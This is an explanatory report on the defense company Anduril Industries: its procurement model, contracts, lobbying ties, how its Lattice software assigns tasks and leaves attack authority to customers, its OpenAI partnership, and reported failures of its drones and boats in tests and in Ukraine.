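# Anduril Industries: autonomous weapons, Lattice, and defense AI policy

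## What is Anduril, and how does it want the Pentagon to buy weapons?

Anduril Industries is an American defense-technology company that makes military drones, missiles, uncrewed submarines and surveillance towers. Five people founded it in 2017. It is based in Costa Mesa, California, and has about 7,000 employees. Its biggest customer is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Most of its products run on its software platform, Lattice, which merges data from many sensors into a single picture and sends tasks to machines and people.

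Much of the public argument about Anduril concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. A weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop" if it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Anduril's founders defend autonomous weapons on moral grounds, but most of what the company has put to Congress concerns how the Pentagon pays for what it buys.

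### Origins and size

Palmer Luckey designed the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset and sold his company to Facebook. He left Facebook in March 2017. He says it fired him for supporting Donald Trump, which Facebook denies. Trae Stephens, who had worked at the data-analysis company Palantir, was by then at the venture-capital firm Founders Fund and wanted a defense startup to invest in. He and Luckey started Anduril with Matt Grimm, Joe Chen and Brian Schimpf, another Palantir employee, who became chief executive and still is.

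Anduril's first business was border surveillance. Its executives pitched the Department of Homeland Security in June 2017, tested their towers on a Texas rancher's land a year later, and won a five-year, $25 million contract from Customs and Border Protection in July 2020. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that Anduril had also taken on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google had announced in June 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not renew its own Maven contract.

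Several of Anduril's best-known products came from companies it bought. Area-I, bought in 2021, made the Altius, a tube-launched drone. Dive Technologies, bought in 2022, made undersea vehicles, and Adranos, bought in 2023, made solid rocket motors. Blue Force Technologies, also bought in 2023, was developing the jet that became Fury. Fury is Anduril's entry in the Air Force's program for collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

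Anduril reported revenue of $2.2 billion for 2025, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). In May 2026, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led a $5 billion funding round that valued the company at $61 billion, about 28 times that revenue. Two months later, two anonymous sources told Jeans and Wang that Anduril was discussing another round at roughly $100 billion, compared with Lockheed Martin's value of $130 billion. A spokesperson said the company had decided nothing. Investors are betting on future growth, and the bet will pay off only if governments start buying autonomous systems in far larger numbers than they do today.

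Anduril's $1 billion factory near Columbus, Ohio, called Arsenal-1, began producing autonomous combat drones in 2026, according to gCaptain's *New Maryland Defense Shipyard Gets $6.6 Billion Commitment and Trump Visit* (2026). Christian Brose, then Anduril's chief strategy officer, told a House committee that at full rate the plant would cover up to 5 million square feet and produce tens of thousands of vehicles and weapons a year (*Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, 2024).

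### Selling finished products

Anduril wants to displace the primes, the large established contractors that deal directly with the Pentagon, such as Lockheed Martin. A prime traditionally waits for the military to write detailed requirements and then develops the weapon at public expense, often under a cost-plus contract, which repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee.

Suppose everyone expects a new drone to cost $100 million to develop, and the supplier's fee is $8 million. If the cost rises to $130 million, the government pays $138 million under a cost-plus contract, and the supplier still earns its $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the supplier loses $22 million.

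Anduril's model goes roughly like this:

1. The company picks a military problem and develops a product with investors' money, before any government has ordered it.
2. Its engineers design for cheap manufacture. Brose told Congress that commercially available parts and materials suffice for nearly 90 percent of the products. One test missile has an airframe that workers press by the method used for fiberglass bathtubs.
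3. Anduril sells the finished product at a fixed price, keeps the margin if it builds for less, and takes the loss if it doesn't.
4. The next product reuses Lattice, so that Anduril does not pay for the same software twice.

Anduril's model of developing weapons with its own money describes some of its products much better than others. Its account of its rocket-motor business, carried by ASDNews, lists $75 million of company money and two Pentagon grants, $14.3 million in December 2024 and $43.7 million in October 2025. Taxpayers thus put up about 44 percent of the total. The Pentagon had good reason to contribute, since it badly wanted a third American supplier of rocket motors and now has one.

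Anduril is taking the same model abroad through local production. Brose suggested in 2024 that later Arsenals could be built in allied countries. Arsenal-2 went to Maryland, but Anduril has formed several foreign partnerships. In 2025 it agreed with Taiwan's state weapons institute to build its Barracuda-500 missile on the island, signed a preliminary agreement on the same missile with the Polish state arms group PGZ, and joined the German manufacturer Rheinmetall to offer European versions of Barracuda and Fury. That November it formed a production alliance for autonomous systems with EDGE, a weapons company in the United Arab Emirates. Britain's Royal Navy bought Lattice in 2019, and Anduril is one of four firms that the UK Ministry of Defence has selected for a "wingman" project, according to Shone (2026), in *Anduril*. China's government imposed sanctions on the company and its executives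 in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. This gives Anduril some reason for concern, because it relies on commercial parts and much of the world's commercial electronics comes from China.

### The case against the old way of buying

Before he joined Anduril, Brose ran the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain. Much of the company's thinking comes from his book *The Kill Chain* (2020). A kill chain is the sequence in which a force works out what is happening, decides what to do and acts. Brose argues that the United States spent decades buying better ships and jets while neglecting the speed of that sequence, and that China meanwhile built forces designed to break it. He would spend less on a few superb machines and more on large numbers of cheap, networked, autonomous ones.

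*Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, Anduril's 2022 mission document, applies the argument to purchasing rules. It blames Robert McNamara, who as defense secretary in the early 1960s gave the Pentagon a planning and budgeting system built for efficiency and predictability. According to the passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document*, McNamara expected no technological surprises from the Soviet Union and so saw little harm in a slow process. The document's remedies include giving prime contracts to software companies, judging contests on working products instead of written proposals, and recompeting large programs frequently.

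Schimpf made the same requests to a House subcommittee. *Statement of Brian Schimpf* (Schimpf, 2023) credits Congress with making research and prototype money easy for a new company to get. The trouble, he said, comes when a prototype works and no production order follows. He wanted "bake-offs" between real products, each quickly followed by a substantial Pentagon contract. He also wanted officials to judge programs by how many contests led to useful equipment and how soon.

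Brose gave the most detailed version in testimony in December 2024. He listed munitions the Pentagon planned to buy in its fiscal 2024 budget request, including 118 long-range anti-ship missiles and 34 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Most of the munitions on his list cost several million dollars each. He said war games suggest that American forces would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China. He blamed both officials and the prime contractors. Officials, he said, load every conceivable requirement onto a weapon because they may not get another chance for a generation, and the contractors go along because hard-to-build products keep competitors out and the extra costs "simply get charged to the government on cost-plus contracts."

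The procurement numbers are the strong part of this argument because they come from the government's own budget and hold regardless of who sells the replacement. Brose's favorite comparison is weaker. He compared a missile that costs $1.35 million and is produced at a rate of 525 a year with a Tesla plant that makes four to five thousand cars a week at $37,000 each. But Tesla has millions of possible customers, while a missile maker has only the Pentagon and the allies it approves. Some of the gap comes from design, as Brose says, and some from how few missiles are ordered. A cheaper design won't fix the low orders unless Congress also pays for more missiles. Schimpf's testimony addresses this problem by asking mainly for large production contracts, though he has an interest in winning them.

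Acquisition Talk, a blog broadly friendly to the mission document, objected that it did not ask Congress to give program managers flexible funds that they can move between projects. The blog saw this as the main remedy if McNamara's budgeting is the problem.

A more worrying objection is that fixed prices are risky when requirements and costs are uncertain. Mathews (2026), in *A turning point at the Pentagon*, notes that the Pentagon tends to use them only where both sides understand the requirements and the costs. They have gone badly elsewhere. Boeing took on the KC-46 tanker aircraft under a fixed-price contract of between $4.4 billion and $4.9 billion and absorbed more than $7 billion in losses. Its finance chief said in 2023 that the company did not intend to sign any more fixed-price development contracts. Anduril's answer is that it finishes the inventing before it quotes a price.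 That works for a small drone but is harder to believe for a jet or a large submarine, whose faults may appear only after years of use. A loss on the KC-46's scale would be more than three times Anduril's 2025 revenue. Matthew Steckman, then Anduril's president and chief business officer, told Mathews that moving this risk from government to industry was the whole point. That is a reasonable aim, but the risk returns to the government if the supplier goes out of business.

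Anduril's quarrel with the primes is less clear-cut than the rhetoric suggests. Schimpf and Brose both told Congress that the country still needs some "exquisite" systems, their word for expensive, hand-built ones. Nuclear submarines are such systems, and Anduril plans to make parts for them. In October 2026 it announced a $3.7 billion shipyard near Baltimore, Arsenal-2, which will supply Virginia-class parts to General Dynamics Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls, the two primes that build the submarines. *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Brose, by then Anduril's president, told reporters the main focus was Virginia-class components, not new drones.

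In December 2024, Anduril announced a partnership with Palantir to make military data usable for AI. The Financial Times reported that month that the two companies were talking to SpaceX, OpenAI and others about bidding for Pentagon work as a consortium.

### The $20 billion contract

In March 2026 Anduril got something close to the purchasing arrangement it had been asking for. The U.S. Army (2026) announced a single "enterprise contract" for the company's commercial products, to replace more than 120 separate procurement actions. The contract runs for five years, with an option for five more, and has an estimated value of up to $20 billion.

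The $20 billion in headlines about the deal is a ceiling, the most that buyers may order under the contract, and the Army's announcement is explicit that this amount has not been ordered or paid. The first order was for $87 million, about 0.4 percent of the ceiling, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities*. If the Army and other agencies spent the full amount evenly over ten years, they would pay Anduril $2 billion a year, nearly as much as its entire revenue in 2025.

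Steckman described the contract to reporters as "an ordering guide" from which any federal buyer can pick Anduril products. Terms and prices are already settled, which saves weeks of negotiation on each purchase. Every order has a fixed price, so Anduril pays for any overruns. Discounts grow as the government spends more in a year. The Army also now buys directly from Anduril, so it avoids the markups other contractors added when they resold Anduril's products. The Army signed a similar agreement with Palantir in 2025, which merged about 75 contracts into one lasting ten years with a ceiling of $10 billion. Mathews notes that Anduril's contract covers hardware as well as software and has twice the ceiling.

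The U.S. Army says the contract "will not substitute for competition on any future programs." Taken literally, that protects rivals when the Army starts something new, but it does less for them in ordinary buying, where business could drift toward one supplier without anyone behaving badly. An officer who needs a drone detector this quarter can order Anduril's from a price list or run a contest that takes months, and volume discounts make each further Anduril purchase a little cheaper. Steckman said there would be a push to bring other Pentagon and federal spending under the contract.

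With the first order, the Pentagon task force responsible for defense against drones chose Lattice as its command-and-control software, which people use to see incoming drones and direct the response. DefenseScoop quotes officials who expect Lattice to become a common backbone for military units and federal agents, with sensors and weapons from many makers attached to it. That is good for a small company that makes a single radar, since it can connect its product to Lattice, but worse for companies that make rival software. Once hundreds of units have connected their equipment to Lattice and trained their people on it, a competitor has to offer a better product and also cover the cost of switching.

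In its mission document, Anduril recommends that the government prevent lock-in by insisting on open technical interfaces, and that officials "weigh the costs, not just the benefits" of demanding more rights over a supplier's software. Open interfaces make it easier to replace a sensor, but they help less with the central software, which Anduril still owns. Anduril also recommends recompeting large programs often. This would help more, and the Army could do it when the five-year base period ends in 2031.

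### Lobbying and ties to government

Companies that lobby in Washington must report each quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. For April to June 2026, Anduril (2026) reported expenses of $460,000, a rate of about $1.8 million a year. The filing covers the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill (H.R. 8800 and S. 4784), defense and homeland-security spending bills, and arms export rules. Anduril's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July to September 2025 and its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for October to December 2025 list the equivalent bills for fiscal 2026, along with "acquisition policy" and border surveillance towers. The later report also lists the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law Trump signed in July 2025.

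The forms list the topics Anduril lobbied on but not the positions it took, so they cannot prove that it asked for any particular clause. The 2025 act provided about $6 billion for border technology and barred spending that money on surveillance towers that Customs and Border Protection had not tested and accepted as autonomous. The Intercept reported at the time that only Anduril's towers qualified. Anduril lobbied on the towers, but the public record does not show who wrote the condition. The filings for late 2025 and spring 2026 name the act itself, but it was already law by then.

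Purchasing policy has also moved in the direction Anduril wanted. An executive order of April 2025 directed the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and faster forms of contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said later that year that his department would work only with suppliers who put "speed and volume above all else." Schimpf had asked for much of this in 2023, but so had many people with no financial interest in the changes, and members of both parties in Congress were already passing similar reforms before he testified. It is therefore unclear how much Anduril influenced the new policy.

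Anduril's personal ties to government and the Trump family give it access and familiarity, but they don't show that anyone changed a decision. Stephens served on Trump's Defense Department transition team after the 2016 election, before Anduril existed, and later sat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Brose previously worked in the Senate. The lobbyists named in the filings include Josh Altman, a former adviser to Senator Jon Ossoff who also worked in the Pentagon's legislative office, and Maggie Frankel, a former adviser to Senator Dave McCormick. Donald Trump Jr. is an investor, according to Shone, and 1789 Capital, the firm where he is a partner, took part in Anduril's June 2025 funding round.

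Michael Obadal was a senior director at Anduril until September 2025, when he became under secretary of the Army, the service's second-ranking civilian post. During his nomination, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him to sell Anduril stock that he had planned to keep. Federal law forbids officials to take part in decisions that affect their own holdings, so what he sold and which matters he stayed out of are relevant to the Army contract that followed six months after he took office. The Army's announcement of that contract quotes two other officials and does not mention him. His ties to Anduril create a potential conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that he acted on it.

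In late September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, and gave Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich 120 days to carry it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). This raised ethics concerns because Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX could both benefit from what the study recommends about autonomous weapons (McQue and Bowman, 2026, *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*). Days later the Navy awarded Anduril a submarine contract worth up to $2.9 billion. The Pentagon said, "There's really nothing to see here." It is probably right about the timing, because a contract of that size takes more than a week to negotiate. The concern is about later contracts, since Luckey owns part of Anduril and is helping the Pentagon decide which weapons it will want.

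At the launch of Anduril's Baltimore shipyard, Trump said that "American taxpayers will receive a 40% stake in the new shipyard," but did not explain how, gCaptain reported. *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play* (Williams, 2026) also attributes the figure to Trump but calls it "approximate." Maryland and Baltimore County have promised about $481 million more, if local legislators approve it. Schimpf told Congress in 2023 that the country could not rebuild its arsenal through "centralized industrial policy." The Baltimore plan is closer to what Brose said a year later, that Anduril expected governments to invest alongside it in future factories. If the stake goes through, the federal government will be both a part-owner of the yard and the source of its orders. Any official who wants to move submarine work to a cheaper competitor will then be proposing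 to cut the value of something the government owns.

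## How does Lattice work, and what does it leave to people?

Anduril publishes documentation for programmers who want to connect their own equipment to Lattice. It explains fairly clearly how the software handles information, but is much less clear about who may order an attack.

### From sensor readings to a shared picture

The basic unit in Lattice is the entity, a data record for anything an operator might care about. Anduril's *Entities overview* sorts entities into assets, which can accept instructions; tracks, such as a bird or an incoming drone, which sensors follow but friendly forces do not directly control; and shapes or points on the map, such as an airfield.

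Each record includes its source and normally has an expiry time, after which Lattice deletes it. In the sample code in Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, a drone publishes its position every five seconds, and each update expires after one minute. If the drone stops publishing, it disappears from the map about a minute later.

Records also label whose side something is on. Anduril's *Entity* lists six labels: friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, unknown, suspicious and hostile. A record can include a quality score from 0 to 15 and an ellipse showing how uncertain the position is. A sensor that measures only an object's direction can publish a line of bearing without a position.

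When a radar and a camera both detect the same drone, Lattice has two tracks for one object. A data service, a program that processes records in the background, can link the tracks and use one to represent both. This is part of sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Linking the tracks of two different drones by mistake can hide an attacker, because the two then look like one. Operators can therefore link or separate tracks by hand, and their choices normally override the software's.

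The one exception is a link that applies only at one location, which outranks any link shared across the network, even if software made the local link and a person made the shared one. This is reasonable when communications are poor, but it means two units can see different pictures of the same airspace.

A node in this network can be a vehicle, a command post or a single soldier, according to ASDNews (2026). Nodes exchange data over Lattice Mesh, which does not depend on one central server, so each can keep working when its connection fails. Anduril's *Principles* traces this design to the first Sentry surveillance towers, which ran their own vision software and sorted suspected threats "independent of a human operator."

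In December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave Anduril a $100 million agreement to expand the mesh, committing about $33 million at the time (GovCon Wire, *Anduril Secures $100M Award to Scale Tactical Data Mesh System*, 2024). Palmieri, an official from that office, told Breaking Defense (2024) that the Pentagon could use Anduril's mesh and still invite other companies to write the applications. That would reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Anduril for applications, but not for the mesh itself.

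Either a person or a program can change labels, which matter most when weapons are involved. Anduril's *Override entity components* gives the example of a tower that publishes a track labeled unknown. An operator following local procedures concludes that the track is suspect and changes the label, and Lattice sends the new label to every node. If two nodes change the same label at once, Lattice keeps the later change. It records the source of only the latest change. After a mistaken attack, investigators could see from the entity record who set the final label, but they would need separate logs kept by the customer to see who set the one before it.

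### From the picture to an action

A task is an instruction whose progress Lattice follows. Anduril's *Tasks overview* allows a machine, a group of machines, a piece of software or a person to receive one. The usual sequence is this:

1. A person or a program creates a task, such as investigating a track, and assigns it to a machine.
2. Lattice sends the task, provided that the machine has listed that kind of task among the things it can do.
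3. The machine confirms receipt, then accepts or rejects the task.
4. It reports that it has started and, at the end, that it has succeeded or failed.

An operator usually fills in a task's details on a screen and presses "Execute Task." But a program can also create a task through Anduril's *CreateTask*, so this step doesn't require a person.

Lattice cancels a task immediately if it has not yet sent it to a machine. After that, according to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, Lattice passes the cancellation request to the machine, whose software can accept or refuse it. One sample error message reads "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled." A refusal is harmless when the machine is a camera, but it matters a great deal for a weapon with a human on the loop, because that arrangement depends on the person being able to stop an attack. The documentation covers machines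 in general, so it does not show how any particular weapon responds.

Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older page, lists 19 task types. Most involve moving, searching or watching, but one is called Strike. Its format has fields for the target, the number and type of payloads, the time of impact and the angle of approach, but none for approval. In Anduril's newer guide, *Define a task*, customers write their own task types, so the older list may not match what any military unit uses today.

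Lattice's data format also includes an "engagement zone," which Anduril describes as allowing an attack on an entity that comes within another entity's zone. Anduril doesn't explain whether the attack follows automatically or a person must still approve it.

The public documentation does not show how a military force authorizes attacks through Lattice. The same message format would work with a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or neither. Which of these applies depends on the customer's permissions and rules and on the software inside each weapon, none of which Anduril describes in the documentation.

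### A sample program that acts by itself

Removing a person from a routine decision in Lattice takes little code. *Auto Reconnaissance*, a sample program on Anduril's GitHub page, watches every entity that arrives in Lattice and measures the distance between tracks and a friendly asset. When a non-friendly track comes within a set distance (5 miles by default), the program labels it suspicious and creates a task that sends the asset to investigate.

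No one approves either step. The program is a teaching example with a simulated asset, a simulated track and no weapon, so it isn't evidence that Lattice attacks anything by itself. Skipping approval is sensible here, because an operator who had to approve every look at every passing object would soon stop paying attention.

The sample program's weak point is that it labels a non-friendly track "suspicious" for coming close. Anduril's guide to overrides tells users and programs to change a label only if they are certain of the new value. Read literally, "non-friendly" would also include neutral tracks, such as the bird Anduril's documentation gives as an example. Sending a drone to look at a bird wastes only a little battery, but the new label can spread to every node, where another program or a hurried operator may treat it as somebody's judgment.

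The version in Anduril's *Sample apps* replaces the investigation with a custom task that makes the asset orbit, but it still picks the asset and assigns the task automatically.

### Why defenders stop approving every shot

In an example with invented numbers, a drone flies toward a base at 40 meters a second, and radar first detects it 8 kilometers away. The defenders have set an alert line at 5 kilometers. The drone crosses that line after 75 seconds and reaches the base 125 seconds later.

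Suppose an operator takes 30 seconds to check a track and approve an attack on it. In 125 seconds, one operator can approve attacks on at most four drones. If twenty arrive together, sixteen get through before anyone has decided whether to attack them. In practice more would get through, because an interceptor also needs time to reach its target.

If the base brought in more people, five operators could just about handle the twenty drones at four each, as long as no two picked the same one. One operator could get through all twenty by spending six seconds on each, but that is hardly enough time to check anything. Starting at 8 kilometers would give one operator 200 seconds, enough for six drones.

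An operator can't properly check twenty drones in two minutes, so defenders move toward supervising a system. They decide in advance what it may attack and where, and an operator watches and can stop it. But an operator without time to check each target also can't reliably spot a friendly aircraft that the system has mistaken for a drone. Supervision therefore works only if the software makes few mistakes or flags the doubtful cases.

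A communications delay uses up the same time. One of Lattice's two connection types sends a signal every 30 seconds by default to show that the link to a machine is working, though programmers can shorten the interval to one second. The drone in the example flies 1.2 kilometers in 30 seconds.

The argument is also much stronger for defending a base against drones than for attacking a building or a ship. Planners often have hours to choose a fixed target, so lack of time is no reason to skip approval.

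### Who decides what, product by product

The division of work between people and machines varies considerably across Anduril's products. The table is based on the company's public descriptions, which cover what a machine can do in more detail than the rules customers set.

| Product | What the machine does | What a person decides | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry tower | Detects, classifies and follows people, vehicles and drones | Whether and how to respond | Error rates at customers' sites |
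| Anvil, a small interceptor drone | Flies to a hostile drone and rams it; one version carries explosives | Whether to attack | Whether customers can turn off the approval step |
| Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor | Flies to an aircraft or drone; can return and land if unused | Whether to attack | How many one operator may supervise in combat |
| Pulsar, a jammer | Detects radio signals and disrupts drones' links | How to set it up, and when to intervene | Whether each use of jamming needs approval |
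| Ghost, a reconnaissance drone | Flies a route, searches and follows objects | Where to go and what to watch | How units use its automatic tracking |
| Altius, a tube-launched drone | Flies and searches; armed versions are loitering munitions | The mission and the target | What an armed version does if it loses its link |
| Bolt-M, a portable attack drone | Follows a chosen target and guides itself through the final dive | Where to look, what to follow, how to attack and when | Whether the operator can call off the dive |
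| Barracuda, a family of cruise missiles | Flies to the target; can coordinate with other missiles | The mission and the launch | How far it can change targets in flight |
| Copperhead, a family of underwater vehicles | Travels and searches under water; the armed version works like a torpedo | The mission | Who approves an attack once it is out of contact |

Towers and reconnaissance drones detect and identify objects, and people then decide how to respond. Janes describes a two-year, £3.8 million British base-protection trial in which Sentry towers, ground sensors and Ghost drones detected and classified objects autonomously. The people guarding the base decided separately whether to use force.

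With the attack weapons, the decision comes earlier. Anduril says that Bolt-M can finish its attack after the radio link fails. This is useful against an enemy with jammers. The operator has already chosen the target, so a person is in the loop when the attack begins, but without a link nobody can call it off if a civilian walks into view. Mistakes are easier to correct with Roadrunner, because defenders can launch it early, look more closely at the target and bring it back if they were wrong.

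Anvil, Roadrunner and Pulsar are part of Anduril's counter-drone business, which is probably its most developed. In January 2022, US Special Operations Command chose the company as its counter-drone integrator, under a ten-year contract with a ceiling of nearly $1 billion. An integrator selects sensors and interceptors, some from other companies, and makes them work together. In October 2024, the Pentagon ordered more than 500 Roadrunners, along with Pulsar jammers, for about $250 million.

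The Army later selected Lattice for the counter-drone part of another air-defense program, separately from the task force's choice under the $20 billion contract. Janes cites a company statement that Lattice would manage sensor fusion and "automated fire-control capabilities." That phrase could mean that Lattice calculates how to hit a target a person has approved, or that it also chooses the target.

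In September 2020 the Air Force tested its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to link sensors and weapons across the armed forces. Drones stood in for cruise missiles over a range in New Mexico. Anduril's towers and software detected the drones and passed the tracks to personnel, who decided how to respond.

### Teams of machines

Anduril introduced Lattice for Mission Autonomy in May 2023. The software extends tasking from single machines to teams of uncrewed vehicles that plan and carry out a mission together. For example, an operator might tell six drones to search a valley. The software then divides up the valley, plans the routes, and reassigns the work if one drone is lost.

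For example, an area-search task on Anduril's older tasking page specifies the place to search, the machines taking part, and the zones they must stay inside or avoid. It can also include a "ditch zone," where a drone deliberately crashes when it has finished. The person sets the goal and the limits, and the machines work out the rest. That division is much easier to defend for a search than for an order to find and destroy missile launchers, because the machines would then also have to decide what counts as a launcher.

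The Pentagon wanted this kind of software for Replicator, a program announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, picked Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to develop software for coordinating large groups of uncrewed vehicles. The unit also chose Anduril's Ghost-X drone. By the August 2025 deadline the military had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands, so Replicator tested the coordination software at a smaller scale than planners had intended.

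Menace, a family of portable command posts and field computers, runs Lattice in places with poor connections, far from a data center. Lattice is also replacing the old communications network that links the military's satellite-tracking sensors, and ASDNews (2024) reports that US Space Command required full deployment by the end of 2026. Anduril is also among the companies working on prototype interceptors for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield.

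### The OpenAI partnership

On December 4, 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership limited to counter-drone systems that protect American and allied forces. They planned to explore how OpenAI's models could quickly combine time-sensitive data, reduce the burden on operators and improve their understanding of a situation. Anduril would supply its data on drone threats and operations for training.

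Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name. The new version dropped those words but still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said its partnership with Anduril complied with the policy because the purpose was to protect people from drones.

The Washington Post reported that month that some OpenAI employees had questioned the deal in internal messages. They asked how OpenAI would stop its technology from being used against aircraft with people aboard, and one objected that the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Others supported the deal. The worry about crewed aircraft is serious because software that helps an operator assess an approaching drone could also help assess an approaching helicopter. The limit in the announcement was a promise about use, and outsiders have no good way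 to check whether it is being kept.

Little is public about what the partnership has delivered. Anduril's *Building with Lattice* lists "generative AI synthesis of track pictures" among the services that developers could add to the software. That fits the task the companies described, but the page does not name OpenAI.

OpenAI's military work has grown well beyond drone defense. In June 2025 it received a Pentagon prototype contract with a ceiling of $200 million. In February 2026 it agreed to provide models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI says the agreement bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control, so the protection depends on that law and policy. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need them on board.

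A large language model is poorly suited to steering an interceptor because it often takes a second or more to produce an answer from text and other data. The software that guides a weapon like Bolt-M does a narrower job many times a second. A vision model finds the target in each camera frame, a tracking program estimates where it will be in the next, and a guidance program steers toward it. A drone flying at 40 meters a second moves about 1.3 meters between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, but 80 meters during a two-second answer from a language model.

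A language model can influence an attack even if it doesn't steer anything. If it summarizes a set of tracks as "probable attack drones," the operator with 30 seconds per approval has little time to check. The operator still decides, but largely on the basis of what the model wrote.

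## How well have Anduril's systems worked in tests and in use?

An operator who relies on Lattice needs to know how often the software and the weapons attached to it fail. Evidence on that comes from four settings, and some of them deserve more trust than others:

- In a company demonstration, Anduril chooses the conditions and decides what to publish.
- In a military trial, troops or officials use the equipment, often with the company's engineers beside them.
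- In an independent operational test, testers who answer to neither the supplier nor the buying office give the equipment to ordinary troops in realistic conditions and count how often it works.
- Combat is the most realistic setting, but armies keep most of the results secret.

Very little of the public evidence about Anduril's own products comes from independent operational tests. That may not change soon, because Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office to fewer than 50 people in May 2025.

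### Ukraine

Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022. The drones performed poorly under Russian jamming, and four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Ukrainian soldiers were frustrated with them. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could push a drone off course. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. In December 2023 it delivered a redesigned model, Ghost X, which it says fixed the earlier faults.

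Anduril sent about 100 of its tube-launched Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) reported that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. In March 2025, Britain announced a £30 million contract, paid for by an international fund, to send more. Its defense ministry told Reuters that the drones had gone to Ukraine's navy, "who have expressed their satisfaction with them."

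Both reports could easily be true. The navy wanted the drones for the Black Sea, where conditions differ from those at the front, and it received them at least a year after the SBU's bad experience. But the praise is weak evidence, because it came from a navy that got the drones free and was passed on by the government that bought them.

Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets." He may be right, but outsiders have no way to check, because Anduril has published no list of targets and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws. DroneXL published a photograph of the remains of an armed Altius recovered in Ukraine, which shows that Ukrainian forces used the weapon but not what it hit.

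DroneXL also compares Luckey's claim with a Ukrainian minister's statement that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. That figure shows that Western companies supplied only a small share of the drones, but it is consistent with Luckey's claim, since a few hundred drones could destroy some very expensive targets.

Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that, by the company's account, electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent early in the fighting. Taiwan's order for nearly 300 Altius drones was worth an estimated $300 million, or about $1 million each, though the price probably included launchers and support. At a 10 percent hit rate, each hit would take about ten drones and cost about $10 million. At that cost, Altius would make sense against a radar or a ship but not against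 a truck.

The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel has helped Anduril's sales pitch. WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* describes cheap Iranian drones hitting oil fields and military targets while American stockpiles of expensive weapons reportedly ran down. This is a good reason to want cheaper interceptors, but it doesn't show that Anduril's interceptors work.

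### The failures of 2025

In late November 2025, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported a series of test failures from that year. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarizes most of them. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the company, gives more detail on the boats. The Daily Wire's *Crashed drones from defense startup highlight American ingenuity not failure*, an article sympathetic to Anduril, explains the engine damage.

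| Month and system | Setting | What happened | Cause or reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, Ghost X | Army exercise in Germany | The drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers | A rotor fault, which Anduril says it fixed |
| May, Lattice on drone boats | Navy exercise | More than a dozen boats stopped in the water, and crews towed them in until 9 a.m. | A software fault, which Anduril says it fixed before testing resumed |
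| August, Fury | Ground run before a planned test flight | The engine suffered damage | A nail, according to The Daily Wire |
| August, Anvil interceptor | Development test in Oregon | The drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire | Luckey says fires are common at weapons sites |
| November, Altius | Air Force test at Eglin, Florida | One drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground, and a second spiraled down in a separate test | "Isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, Anduril says |

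The boat failures are more worrying than the nail in Fury's engine, which was a housekeeping lapse and isn't evidence about the aircraft's design. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and idled. Stopping is a sensible default when a machine malfunctions, and the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But the stopped boats became a hazard to other vessels, and in a war they would have been easy targets.

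The boats also show a weakness in the argument that a force with large numbers of cheap machines can tolerate losing some. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least twelve failing together would be about one in 100 million. But a shared software fault can stop them all at once, and buying more boats that run the same software doesn't reduce that risk.

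In a long and fairly combative reply, Anduril wrote, "We do fail … a lot." It said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and compared a failed test to a SpaceX Starship blowing up on launch. It accused reporters of picking out a few anomalies that seemed to "stem from common sourcing." Schimpf blamed established contractors, according to Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*. He may be right about who tipped off the reporters, but that doesn't affect whether the drones crashed.

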